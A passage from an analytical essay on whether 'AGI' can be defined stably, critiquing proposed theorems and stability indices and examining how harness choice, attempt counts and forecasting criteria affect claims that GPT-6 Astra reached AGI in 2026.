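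This is correct, but it only covers changes larger than the tolerated failure rate δ, and the conclusion about "arbitrarily small" changes doesn't follow. Let f be the agent's failure rate under the original distribution. The tasks it fails are themselves a set of tasks, so a change of size s can raise their total probability by at most s. The breadth axiom therefore survives every change with

s ≤ δ − f

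If an agent fails 3% of the time and the axiom tolerates 5%, the agent keeps its breadth through any change of up to 2%. In Majumdar's mixture, its new failure rate is 0.03 + 0.97η, which exceeds 5% only when η is above 2.06%. An arbitrarily small change can remove the agent's breadth only if the agent already fails exactly as often as the axiom allows.

This is also the worst case, because the agent is certain to fail all the new tasks. If it failed only half of them, they would have to make up about 4.3% of the total. But real changes can be much larger. A company that tests a model on exam questions and then uses it for long coding sessions has replaced nearly all of the tasks. Majumdar is right to worry about fragility, even though the theorem doesn't show that every agent is fragile.

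A later theorem, about changes to individual tasks, has a similar gap. Majumdar claims that the robustness axiom fails if a change such as rewording does significant harm on any positive share of tasks. But the axiom allows some harm, so the proof works only when the limit on harm is zero. If the limit is 5% and rewording spoils 1% of tasks, the agent still passes.

Majumdar finally argues that no procedure can correctly certify AGI for every possible agent from its code, and that an AI system therefore couldn't reliably certify itself or its successors. The argument relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run for ever, whereas these agents have a fixed budget. With a finite list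 of tasks and a time limit, a tester could in principle run the agent on every task. In practice, testers only want to assess the few systems in front of them, and they can accept a margin of error.

### Averaging over every possible environment

Someone who wanted an absolute measure might try to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007. They defined the intelligence of an agent as

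Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(e, π), summed over every computable environment e

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action based on everything that has happened so far. V(e, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment e, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates e, so simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits has about 1,000 times the weight of one that takes 20. The result is a degree of intelligence rather than a yes-or-no answer. The measure sets no limit on computing time, so a slow agent can score as well as a fast one, and nobody can calculate it exactly because no program can find K for every environment.

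The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose environment A takes 10 bits on one reference machine and 110 on another, and environment B takes 110 on the first and 10 on the second. Legg and Hutter's formula then gives A 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as B on the first machine, and the reverse on the second. The choice of machine matters a great deal here because the formula puts most of its weight on short programs. In much of information theory it hardly matters, because it changes lengths by at most a constant, and 100 bits is negligible in a program of a billion bits.

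Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. A theorist can pick a machine on which a very short program produces an environment where an agent gets no more reward once it departs from a certain policy, such as always pressing the same key. On that machine, an agent that only presses that key scores close to the highest mark any agent could get. On some other machines, an agent that is optimal on an ordinary one scores close to the lowest possible mark. Leike and Hutter concluded that intelligence in this sense is entirely subjective.

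Their result goes further than Majumdar's relativity theorem, because every reference machine gives some weight to every computable environment. The ranking of agents can reverse even though no task is left out. Nobody would choose one of these rigged machines to measure intelligence, but there is no agreed account of which machines are natural. Including every task therefore doesn't remove the need to decide how much each one counts.

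### Stable once the terms are fixed

Unlike a model's number of parameters, its general intelligence therefore depends partly on conditions such as the prompt and memory, just as a substance's solubility depends partly on the solvent and temperature. The weights explain most of it, but a claim about a model's general intelligence is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions.

A property can be stable even when a claim about it is incomplete. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road isn't moving relative to its driver, but once everyone agrees to measure from the road, its speed is an ordinary fact. The same goes for AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). If the agent's weights, harness and starting notes are fixed, along with the tasks, their distribution, the performance measure and the budget, the answer can't change from one day to the next.

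Majumdar concludes that "AGI" can only be a "temporary, distribution-relative description of competence". The relativity theorem supports "distribution-relative", but none of the theorems supports "temporary". An agent would stop counting as AGI if it changed as it learned, or if the tasks people cared about drifted far enough. Both could easily happen, but the original claim about the original agent and tasks would still be true.

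The inequality for breadth also measures this kind of stability. If the axiom tolerates a 5% failure rate, an agent that fails 1% of the time keeps its breadth through any change of up to 4% in the mix of tasks. An agent that fails 4.9% of the time also satisfies the axiom today, but it could lose its breadth after a change of just over 0.1%.

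## Can stability be tested and written into the definition?

A definition of AGI could require stability, but testers would then need a way to measure it. Reynolds (2025) proposes one in *From Checklists to Clusters*. He starts from Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain definition and objects that testers run its tests only once. He asks which score should count if a model gets 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems in a new session tomorrow.

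### Abilities and what holds them together

Reynolds treats general intelligence as what the philosopher Richard Boyd called a "homeostatic property cluster", a group of properties that usually occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share many features because they interbreed and have common ancestors, though hybrids blur the boundaries between species.

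For intelligence, the properties are abilities such as reasoning and memory, and the mechanisms are whatever keeps those abilities working under strain. When stress weakens a person's working memory, they can direct their attention more carefully or rely on what they already know. A system without such mechanisms might have all these abilities when tested, but Reynolds wouldn't call it generally intelligent. The general factor in benchmark scores can't be used to tell whether a system has these mechanisms, because it describes differences between models, and the mechanisms have to work within a single model.

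Reynolds would also weight the ten domains unequally, according to how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people and how much other abilities depend on it. In his sample weights, reasoning counts for 14% and speed for 6%. He objects that a system with no long-term storage can still score well, but these weights do little to fix that. Storage counts for only 7%, down from 10%, and GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 64% despite its zero for storage. Any penalty for forgetting therefore has to come from his separate measures of stability.

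### Three indices

The first index, profile stability, concerns a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A tester runs the ten-domain battery under normal conditions, then repeats it after a delay, with less support from the harness, or with reworded questions. For each change, the tester calculates the correlation between the ten original scores and the ten new ones. If r is the average correlation, then

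profile stability = (1 + r) / 2

For durable learning, the tester teaches the system some new facts and procedures, tests it immediately, and tests it again after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week. Each later test takes place in a fresh session without tools or earlier context. The index is the average, over all items and delays, of

later score / score just after teaching

with each ratio capped at 1.

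Error decay measures whether feedback helps. The system gets several attempts at a task, typically five, and e₁ to e₅ are its error rates. Reynolds combines its improvement, I, with its backsliding, B:

I = (e₁ − e₅) / e₁

B = sum of the increases / sum of all changes, up or down

error decay = I × (1 − B)

If errors rose overall, I is zero. Suppose the error rates are 80%, 60%, 70%, 40% and 20%. The improvement is 0.75. The changes add up to 80 points, 10 of them in the wrong direction, so B is 0.125 and the index is about 0.66. (Reynolds illustrates the penalty with an improvement of 0.8 and backsliding of 0.6, but these can't occur together. If errors fall overall, the increases must make up less than half of the changes.)

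He then takes the geometric mean of the three indices. For a system with 0.9 for profile stability, 0.9 for error decay and 0.2 for durable learning, this is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.545

An ordinary average would be 0.67. Reynolds prefers the lower figure because he doesn't think strength in one mechanism can fully make up for weakness in another. He also recommends publishing the three indices next to the combined one so readers can see where a weakness lies.

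### Do the indices measure stability?

Reynolds labels his data as illustrative and leaves the empirical work to others. Some problems are visible without any data, though.

The scale for profile stability is misleading. If a change reshuffles a system's strengths and weaknesses at random, the correlation is zero on average and the index is 0.5. Reynolds treats an index below 0.5 as a sign of collapse, but that requires a negative correlation, meaning that the system tends to become worst at what it used to do best. About half of randomly reshuffled profiles would therefore not count as collapsed.

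Ten domains are also too few for a precise correlation. Suppose one changed condition gives r = 0.7, so that profile stability is 0.85, Reynolds's threshold for a robust profile. His formula for the standard error gives a 95% interval for r of about 0.13 to 0.92. Testing ten changed conditions would narrow the interval to 0.56 to 0.80 if the results were independent, but Reynolds points out that they aren't, because every comparison uses the same baseline scores. He suggests checking the interval by repeatedly resampling the conditions, but this can't reveal an error in the baseline scores because they stay the same in every resample.

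A correlation also ignores the level of the scores. A system that lost half its score in every domain would keep a perfect correlation, so Reynolds wants the change in the average score reported too. He doesn't discuss the opposite problem, which is that the index works worst for the systems closest to AGI. If a system scores between 97% and 99% in every domain and every condition, the differences between its domains are mostly noise, so the correlation could easily be near zero and profile stability near 0.5. Even with perfect marks on the other two indices, its combined score would then be only 0.79. That is too low for the tier of systems that regulators would designate as general-purpose, for which Reynolds suggests a combined score above 0.9 and a high total on the battery.

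Error decay depends heavily on the task. If questions have four options and the feedback is "incorrect, try again", a system that knew nothing could try each option in turn. Its error rates would be 75%, 50%, 25%, 0% and 0%, and it would earn a perfect score. The tasks therefore need open-ended answers, or feedback that doesn't let the system find the answer by elimination.

### What happens overnight

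Waiting 24 hours is a poor stability test for a model with fixed weights, because a clean session tomorrow has the same conditions c as a clean session today, and therefore the same average score S(q, c). If a score falls from 70% to 30% overnight, the first session may have contained useful context that the second lacked, or the second set of problems may have been harder. A tester could check for lost context in five minutes by opening a new session.

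A delay does matter if someone changes the model during it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) points out that companies silently redirect a model name to a different model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network that develops methods for testing advanced AI, adds that providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or with its weights stored less precisely. A delay can also matter if a system's memory store keeps changing or a model keeps learning.

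Reynolds partly anticipates the objection. He notes that a system could have perfect profile stability without learning anything, by "regenerating the same profile from scratch each time", so he measures durable learning separately. But he also predicts that after 72 hours, models with poor durable learning will lose more of their ability to solve new reasoning problems than models with good durable learning. If both groups do equally well, he says, his account of how memory supports reasoning is wrong. A model with fixed weights and no notes should do as well after 72 hours as it did at first on problems that don't depend on earlier sessions, provided the first test also began in a clean session, so the prediction fails for such models even without running the experiment.

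His prediction about real use is more promising. He expects that two systems with similar totals on the battery, but combined stability scores at least 0.2 apart, will diverge within six months of deployment, and that the more stable one will do better on long tasks. If he is right, the indices would be useful despite their flaws.

### Learning with the notes removed

The durable learning result, by contrast, is largely fixed in advance. The retest excludes notes and earlier context, so a model with fixed weights can't retain what it learned and should score zero on anything it couldn't already answer. Because the combined index is a geometric mean, it would then be almost zero too, whatever the other two indices are.

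In practice, the score might be well above zero, but for the wrong reason. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a set of questions before the lesson and 90% just after it. In the next session it is back to 60%, having kept nothing, yet the formula gives 60/90, or 0.67. Reynolds leaves out items that the system already knew almost perfectly, but not those that it partly knew. Subtracting the score before teaching would fix this:

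(later score − score before) / (score just after − score before)

The corrected index would correctly be zero here, but it would still only separate models whose weights change from models whose weights don't. Running the test with the system's own memory store on and then off would be more informative. The result with memory on would depend on how well the system chooses, stores and finds its notes, which can vary a great deal between systems with fixed weights.

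### Does the harness extend an ability or replace one?

Reynolds has a separate test for notes and other support. He calls support "compensation" if it extends an ability the system has, and "contortion" if it stands in for one the system lacks. The tester measures performance with full support, degraded support and none. Degrading the support might mean corrupting 30% of a database, cutting the context window to 20% of its maximum length, or substituting weaker tools. Reynolds gives two invented systems that retrieve facts as examples.

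| | Full support | Degraded support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 45% | 20% |
| System B | 80% | 70% | 65% |

System A reads its facts from a long context and can do little without it, so its support is a contortion. System B searches a database but still does fairly well alone, so its support is compensation. Reynolds counts support as compensation if the system loses less than 20 points at each step and its profile stability is above 0.7. He counts it as contortion if the system loses more than 30 points at the first step or collapses almost completely at the second. He would score systems under degraded or minimal support, so a system that scores 90% in its full harness and 45% without it would get 45%.

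This is a good test of how much ability would remain if the support failed. Three levels of support also give more information than a single comparison, since System A's trouble is visible as soon as its context shrinks. But the size of the loss isn't a reliable sign of where the ability came from. If a harness contains the answers to 15 of 100 tasks, removing it might lower the score from 80% to 65%. That loss is small enough to pass as compensation, although the system solved none of those 15 tasks itself. Conversely, most adults can multiply two five-digit numbers on paper, but few can do it in their heads. This test would class paper as a contortion, even for someone who understands multiplication.

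GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show the same problem. At maximum effort, the model lost 36 points without retained reasoning and compaction, which is more than Reynolds's 30-point mark. It still scored 62.7%, so it can't have lacked the ability. Reynolds's three levels are therefore better for testing whether a product would survive a failure than whether its harness supplies the ability.

### Best, average or worst?

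Testers could report their results in a way that shows the variation, instead of building a stability index. The choice of summary matters even with one harness and one prompt. Suppose two agents both succeed in 70% of their attempts. Agent A solves the same 70 of 100 tasks in every run. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task, independently in each run. These are the expected results over five runs.

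| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks solved all five times | 70% | 16.8% |

Agent B looks better if there is a way to pick out its successes, such as a program that checks the answers. Otherwise, Agent A is easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks to avoid. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, makes this distinction and recommends running every task repeatedly.

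The comment draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues. They break reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the ability to predict one's own failures, and the severity of those failures. They ran each task five times on 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped well with broken tools but failed when someone reworded a request. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary. They used few benchmarks, and newer models may well do better.

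The choice of summary can also decide which model ranks first. Zhang and colleagues ran three models of similar ability in three harnesses, twice each, on 100 software problems. The minimal harness could not recover from errors. The improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
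|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.1 has the best single score, GPT-5.4 has the best average and the best worst-case score, and Kimi K2.6 ranks first if the tester uses only the improved harness. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in the ranking out of a possible nine. That count is fragile, because three of the six depend on gaps of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The gain of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness is much better evidence that the harness mattered.

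None of these summaries is the right one for every purpose, because they answer different questions.

| What the tester reports | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best elicited score | What could the system do if someone found the right setup? | It rises as the tester tries more setups |
| Average | How well will it usually do? | It depends on how common each condition is |
| Worst case | What can a user count on? | It falls as the tester looks harder |
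| Whole distribution | How much do conditions matter? | It gives no single verdict |
| Score in one fixed harness | Which model does better in this harness? | The harness may suit one model |
| Every setting and cost | Can anyone repeat or compare the result? | It leaves the judgement to the reader |

NAAIMES recommends using the average to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. Which score is the worst case depends on the ability being tested. If the test measures how well a model can help someone build a weapon, the worst case for the public is the model's highest score. A safety tester may therefore need the highest elicited score for dangerous abilities and the lowest score for useful ones, such as spotting a drug interaction.

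For the best case, NAAIMES suggests using about 70% to 80% of the questions to tune the prompt and keeping the rest for the final result, so that testers don't tune the prompt to the questions they report. For the worst case, the tester has to limit the conditions, since any model will fail with some prompt. A low percentile of the scores across a realistic list of conditions is more useful than the lowest score anyone can produce.

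*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes replacing the single score with a profile of qualities such as stability across contexts, resistance to suggestion, and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Each profile applies to one version of a system in one field of use, and testers keep checking for drift. This handles silent updates better than a permanent score does. But the profile sets no threshold for how stable a system must be to count as generally intelligent, so anyone who wants a verdict still has to choose one.

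### Fixing the harness or publishing it

Testing models in one fixed harness gives a clean comparison, but only for that harness. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks and stopping rules, to show whether the ranking depends on the harness. Each added condition multiplies the cost, and ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost a total of about $359,000.

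Publishing the settings takes less work. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that lists, among other things, the tools, step limits, rules for compressing context, any lasting memory and the points at which a human has to approve an action. They acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop a developer from picking the harness that makes its model look best. Readers would not know how many other harnesses the developer had tried.

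Current practice falls well short of this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores, about ten points apart, for apparently the same model on the same benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, they still didn't know which to cite. They graded twelve well-known benchmark papers on whether each identified the exact benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The four papers on older, question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66 out of 1, and the eight on agents averaged 0.38. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models, and none fully identified the software environment. One person did all the grading in a single pass, and some of the decisions were debatable. For instance, the original SWE-bench paper got zero for its harness because it tested models directly with a prompt.

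Cost matters because paying for more attempts can raise accuracy. If a system solves a problem 30% of the time and a program can recognise a correct solution, five attempts raise its chance of success to 83%. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, concludes that an improvement means little unless both sides disclose and match their budgets. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the improvement came from a better method or from spending more.

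Official guidance has started to cover some of this, but it is weakest for agents, which depend most on their harness and memory. NAAIMES tells testers to record the model version, provider, prompts and settings, and to run each question several times, but it leaves agents out of its scope. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers agents, but describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST (2026) opened another draft, AI 200-2, for comment in August. For systems that keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also requires recoverability, which ordinary benchmarks don't test. A false note in memory can spoil every later session, so a tester should check whether the system can find and remove it.

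### A definition that includes the conditions

Engineers already define reliability relative to time and circumstances. The international standard that Princeton University cites requires an item to perform "for a given time interval, under given conditions". A definition of AGI could have the same form. Let G(c) be the share of tasks on which a system's average score S(q, c) reaches the required level under conditions c. The definition would then list the conditions and require

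G(c) ≥ 1 − δ for at least a share 1 − ε of them

With δ and ε both at 5%, the system must be competent on 95% of tasks under 95% of conditions. This extends Majumdar's breadth axiom, which allows some failed tasks, by also allowing failure under some conditions. If the claim is about a product, its harness stays fixed and the list of conditions covers wordings, session histories and stored notes. If the claim is about the weights, the list must also include different harnesses.

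A minimum level like this is better than a requirement that scores stay the same, because it doesn't penalise a system for improving. Reynolds's correlation can fall when a system learns a lot in its weakest domain, because that changes the shape of its profile. But a system that forgets everything could stay above the minimum, so anyone who considers learning essential needs a second requirement. A corrected version of durable learning would do, with the system's own memory store switched on.

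The formula also allows a system to fail on different tasks under different conditions. If it fails 5% of tasks under each of ten conditions, up to half the tasks could fail at least once. That may be acceptable for a claim about breadth, since a person can be generally competent and still have a bad day at one task or another. But a hospital that needs the same task done correctly every time would have to require success on that task under every listed condition.

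Someone also has to choose the list, and a developer could choose an easy one. To prevent this, Reynolds sensibly suggests that testers publish the kinds of changes in advance, draw the particular ones at random, and release the random seeds afterwards so that others can check the draw. The developer then has to prepare for the whole range of conditions.

Drawing conditions at random also lets a tester calculate how many tests the definition requires. If a system fell short under 5% of conditions, it would pass under n randomly drawn conditions with probability 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the system is good enough under at least 95% of conditions therefore needs 59 draws with no failures. At about $17,000 per draw, the price of Astra's cheapest run on ARC-AGI-3, testing one system on one benchmark would cost about $1 million. Lowering the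 requirement to 90% of conditions would reduce this to 29 draws and about half the cost.

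## When could anyone say that AGI has arrived?

People who announce that AGI has arrived rarely say under what conditions their claim should hold. Two executives made this claim about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and neither gave a testable definition of AGI.

### The announcements of September 2026

On 3 September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the Astra press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he also said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he once predicted. Gizmodo quotes his guess that people will look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to "about this time".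 No test could refute that guess today, because it is about how people will later use the word.

OpenAI's charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch did not include one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", a sentence that does not mention the harness. Fortune revised Forlini's article the next day to explain the test conditions, but the revised version gives 66% for the Standard harness, while ARC Prize gives 62.7%.

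Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang credited Astra and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he also promised 400,000 more chips on the same day that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

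This was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang answered "I think it's now", then added that Fridman had said a billion but "didn't say forever". On that reading, the company would only need to reach that value briefly. TechSpot (2026) notes that Huang cited the popularity of AI agents in March and Astra in September, and suggests that he may have been trying to sell chips both times.

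Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, complained within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agrees that Huang's post sounded like marketing, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. But Marcus could have rejected Huang's claim using the definition he helped to develop, because it requires long-term memory, which Forrester acknowledges Astra lacks.

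ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra's 62.7% falls well short of that. This criterion is unusually specific because it fixes the harness in advance. But the public may have expected something else. In the spring, when the best models scored below 1%, Semafor presented ARC-AGI-3 as a test that would warn when true AGI arrived. Such a warning wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived, but a reader could easily have taken a score of 99.9% to mean that it had.

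Others doubt the claim because of what the games leave out. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reports that Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's co-founder, sees invention as the main remaining gap. Bauschard settles on the term "proto-AGI". He also cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wants an AGI's abilities to be reasonably consistent as well as broad. By that standard, the gap between Astra's two scores could count as evidence against calling its weights an AGI, though Astra with the Provider Adapter would show little inconsistency, at least on these games.

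### A date that depends on the harness

Suppose two people had agreed to say that AGI arrives on the day a model first scores 85% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, but hadn't discussed the harness. On 3 September 2026, they would have had these results.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's lowest score at any effort setting | 17.5% | 96.7% |
| Astra's highest score at any effort setting | 62.7% | 99.9% |
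| Settings at which it reaches 85% | none of six | all six |

One of them could say that AGI arrived that day, and the other that it hadn't. They couldn't settle the disagreement by choosing a different effort setting or by objecting to the best of six runs. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much either, since any figure between 62.7% and 96.7% would leave them divided.

How far apart their dates would be depends on the pace of progress. As a rough guide,

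delay = points still missing / points gained per month

Astra was 22.3 points short in the Standard harness. The best score in the official harness had risen by about 33 points in the six weeks since Claude Opus 5, so at that pace the second person would have waited only about four more weeks. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year, the wait would have been more than two years. Scores don't rise in a straight line, but a forecast that doesn't specify the harness will clearly be off by less time when progress is fast.

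The second person still couldn't name the day with confidence, because ARC Prize's list of later results doesn't give the harness.

A threshold date can also move backwards. NVIDIA got far better play out of an existing model, Opus 5, than its official score suggested. If an engineer builds a harness next year in which an old model passes 85% on the semi-private games, anyone who credits the weights will have to say that AGI arrived unnoticed when the old model did, while those who credit the whole system will date it from the new harness.

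### What the forecasting questions specify

Forecasters have thought harder than most about wording, because somebody eventually has to decide who was right. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, has two well-known questions about AGI. An older wording of the easier one, now known as the "weakly general AI" question, appears in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single system to do four things:

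- reliably pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The last of these involves memory, although the question doesn't mention it. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. Even at 100 tokens per frame, that is about two billion tokens, far more than current context windows hold. A system that needed most of its 100 hours would have to keep what it learned through training, notes or compaction, and the question allows any of them. It also doesn't rule out training the model specifically on the game.

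The question requires the system to be "unified", not "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one task. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a claim, passed on by Ethan Mollick, that GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the pronoun criterion and GPT-4 the SAT criterion. Even if the claim is true, three models that each met one criterion don't satisfy the question.

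The rule is less clear when the model builds the specialised parts itself. ARC Prize also ran Astra in an experimental harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra made a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. The tools resemble a set of specialised subsystems, but a single general model produced them, so it seems reasonable to call the collection unified as long as no engineer chose the parts.

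The harder question is about the "first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its criteria. To qualify, a system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, pass exams in many subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

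The number of attempts matters a lot here. Under the criteria, a single demonstration is enough for the conversation and the car, even though the system is supposed to pass the conversation "reliably". A robot that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of assembling the car at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.9²⁰), and its makers don't have to report the failures.

The programming criterion is stricter. It counts only one answer per problem and excludes results where someone generates several answers and picks the best. But a modern harness can generate several answers and pick the best before it submits one. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, a harness that can recognise a correct program will reach 91% with two attempts. This counts as one answer only if the harness is part of the system.

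Copies of the criteria also differ. In the Manifold version, the system must average 90% on the exams and score at least 75% in every subject. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* omits the minimum for each subject. The exams cover 57 subjects, so a system that scored 95% in 56 of them and 40% in the other would average about 94%. It would meet the exam requirement in the Longterm Wiki copy but not in the Manifold version.

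Either Metaculus question can also resolve if the developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria. In that case the developers choose the conditions, and forecasters may never learn what they were. The official date is then the day the system and its capabilities first became public, which for Astra would be later than the day its training finished.

### A definition based on jobs and costs

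The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, uses a much more demanding definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as an AI system on commercial sale that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

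Two of these conditions restrict the harness, though neither specifies which one to use. If the product must be on sale, a private laboratory setup doesn't count. A cost limit restricts how many attempts the system can make and how long it can think. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a job, but it shows how such a limit would work. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the limit would be about $64. Astra's runs at maximum effort cost about $475 per game in the Standard harness and $315 with the adapter. On that comparison, even the adapter runs, which achieved the near-perfect score, cost almost five times the limit.

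The definition doesn't explicitly require memory across sessions. Many occupations need it, but the 10% of tasks that a system may fail could include the ones that depend on remembering a client from last year. The definition also sets no minimum period for which the system must sustain its performance. The panel makes the final decision, since the forecast is about whether most of its members will agree that AGI exists. A member who judges products will look at different evidence from one who judges models in a neutral harness.

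The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. In March 2026, the median on the harder Metaculus question was September 2032. The two groups were forecasting different events, so the 18-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree. The Metaculus question requires a robot to build a model car once, while the panel's question requires a product that beats excellent professionals in every office job at a reasonable price.

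### When money depended on the answer

Until April 2026, a decision that AGI had arrived could have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft under their revenue-sharing agreement, which referred to AGI. iClarified (2026) reports that an independent panel would have determined whether OpenAI had reached it. In their announcements, the companies described who would decide but did not specify a harness, number of attempts or period of time. In December 2024, The Information had reported that the companies privately defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Using that figure would have avoided arguments about benchmarks, but profits also depend on prices and competitors, which have little to do with a system's intelligence.

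On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement. Willison (2026) compares the two statements and concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the new terms the same way. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft (2026) published the same text, which also gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

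If the clause had survived until September, a panel might have had to choose between Astra's two scores, with a lot of money depending on the choice. A calendar date avoids that problem. The change also made it easier for Brockman to speak freely. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes.

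A market on the betting site Polymarket pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created AGI, according to the rules Struct reproduces. No test of the system is required. Traders could still dispute whether Brockman's statement counts, because he is an official representative but was giving a personal opinion.

| Criterion | Fixes the harness? | Several attempts? | One unified system? | Memory across sessions? | Minimum duration? |
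|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" (older wording) | No | Mostly unstated | Yes | Unstated | No |
| "First general AI system" | No | One success is enough for the conversation and the car | Yes | Unstated | Two hours, for the conversation only |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No, but the system must be on sale | Limited by cost | Implied | Only where a job needs it | No |
| OpenAI–Microsoft agreement before April 2026 | Not in the announcements | Not in the announcements | Not in the announcements | Not in the announcements | Not in the announcements |
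| Polymarket | No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | No |

### Forecasting a narrower event

Some forecasters avoid the term "AGI" or tie it to something more specific. FutureSearch compares researchers who have each published at least two forecasts, using a definition their work roughly shares: most purely cognitive labour is automatable "at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". Using a common definition allows FutureSearch to show how each researcher's expectations changed, without mixing in changes of meaning.

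*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, uses a still narrower milestone that covers a single job, the "superhuman coder". A company reaches it when 5% of its computing budget can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the best engineer. This definition specifies the budget, the speed and the kind of work but not the harness, presumably because the company would use the best one it had.

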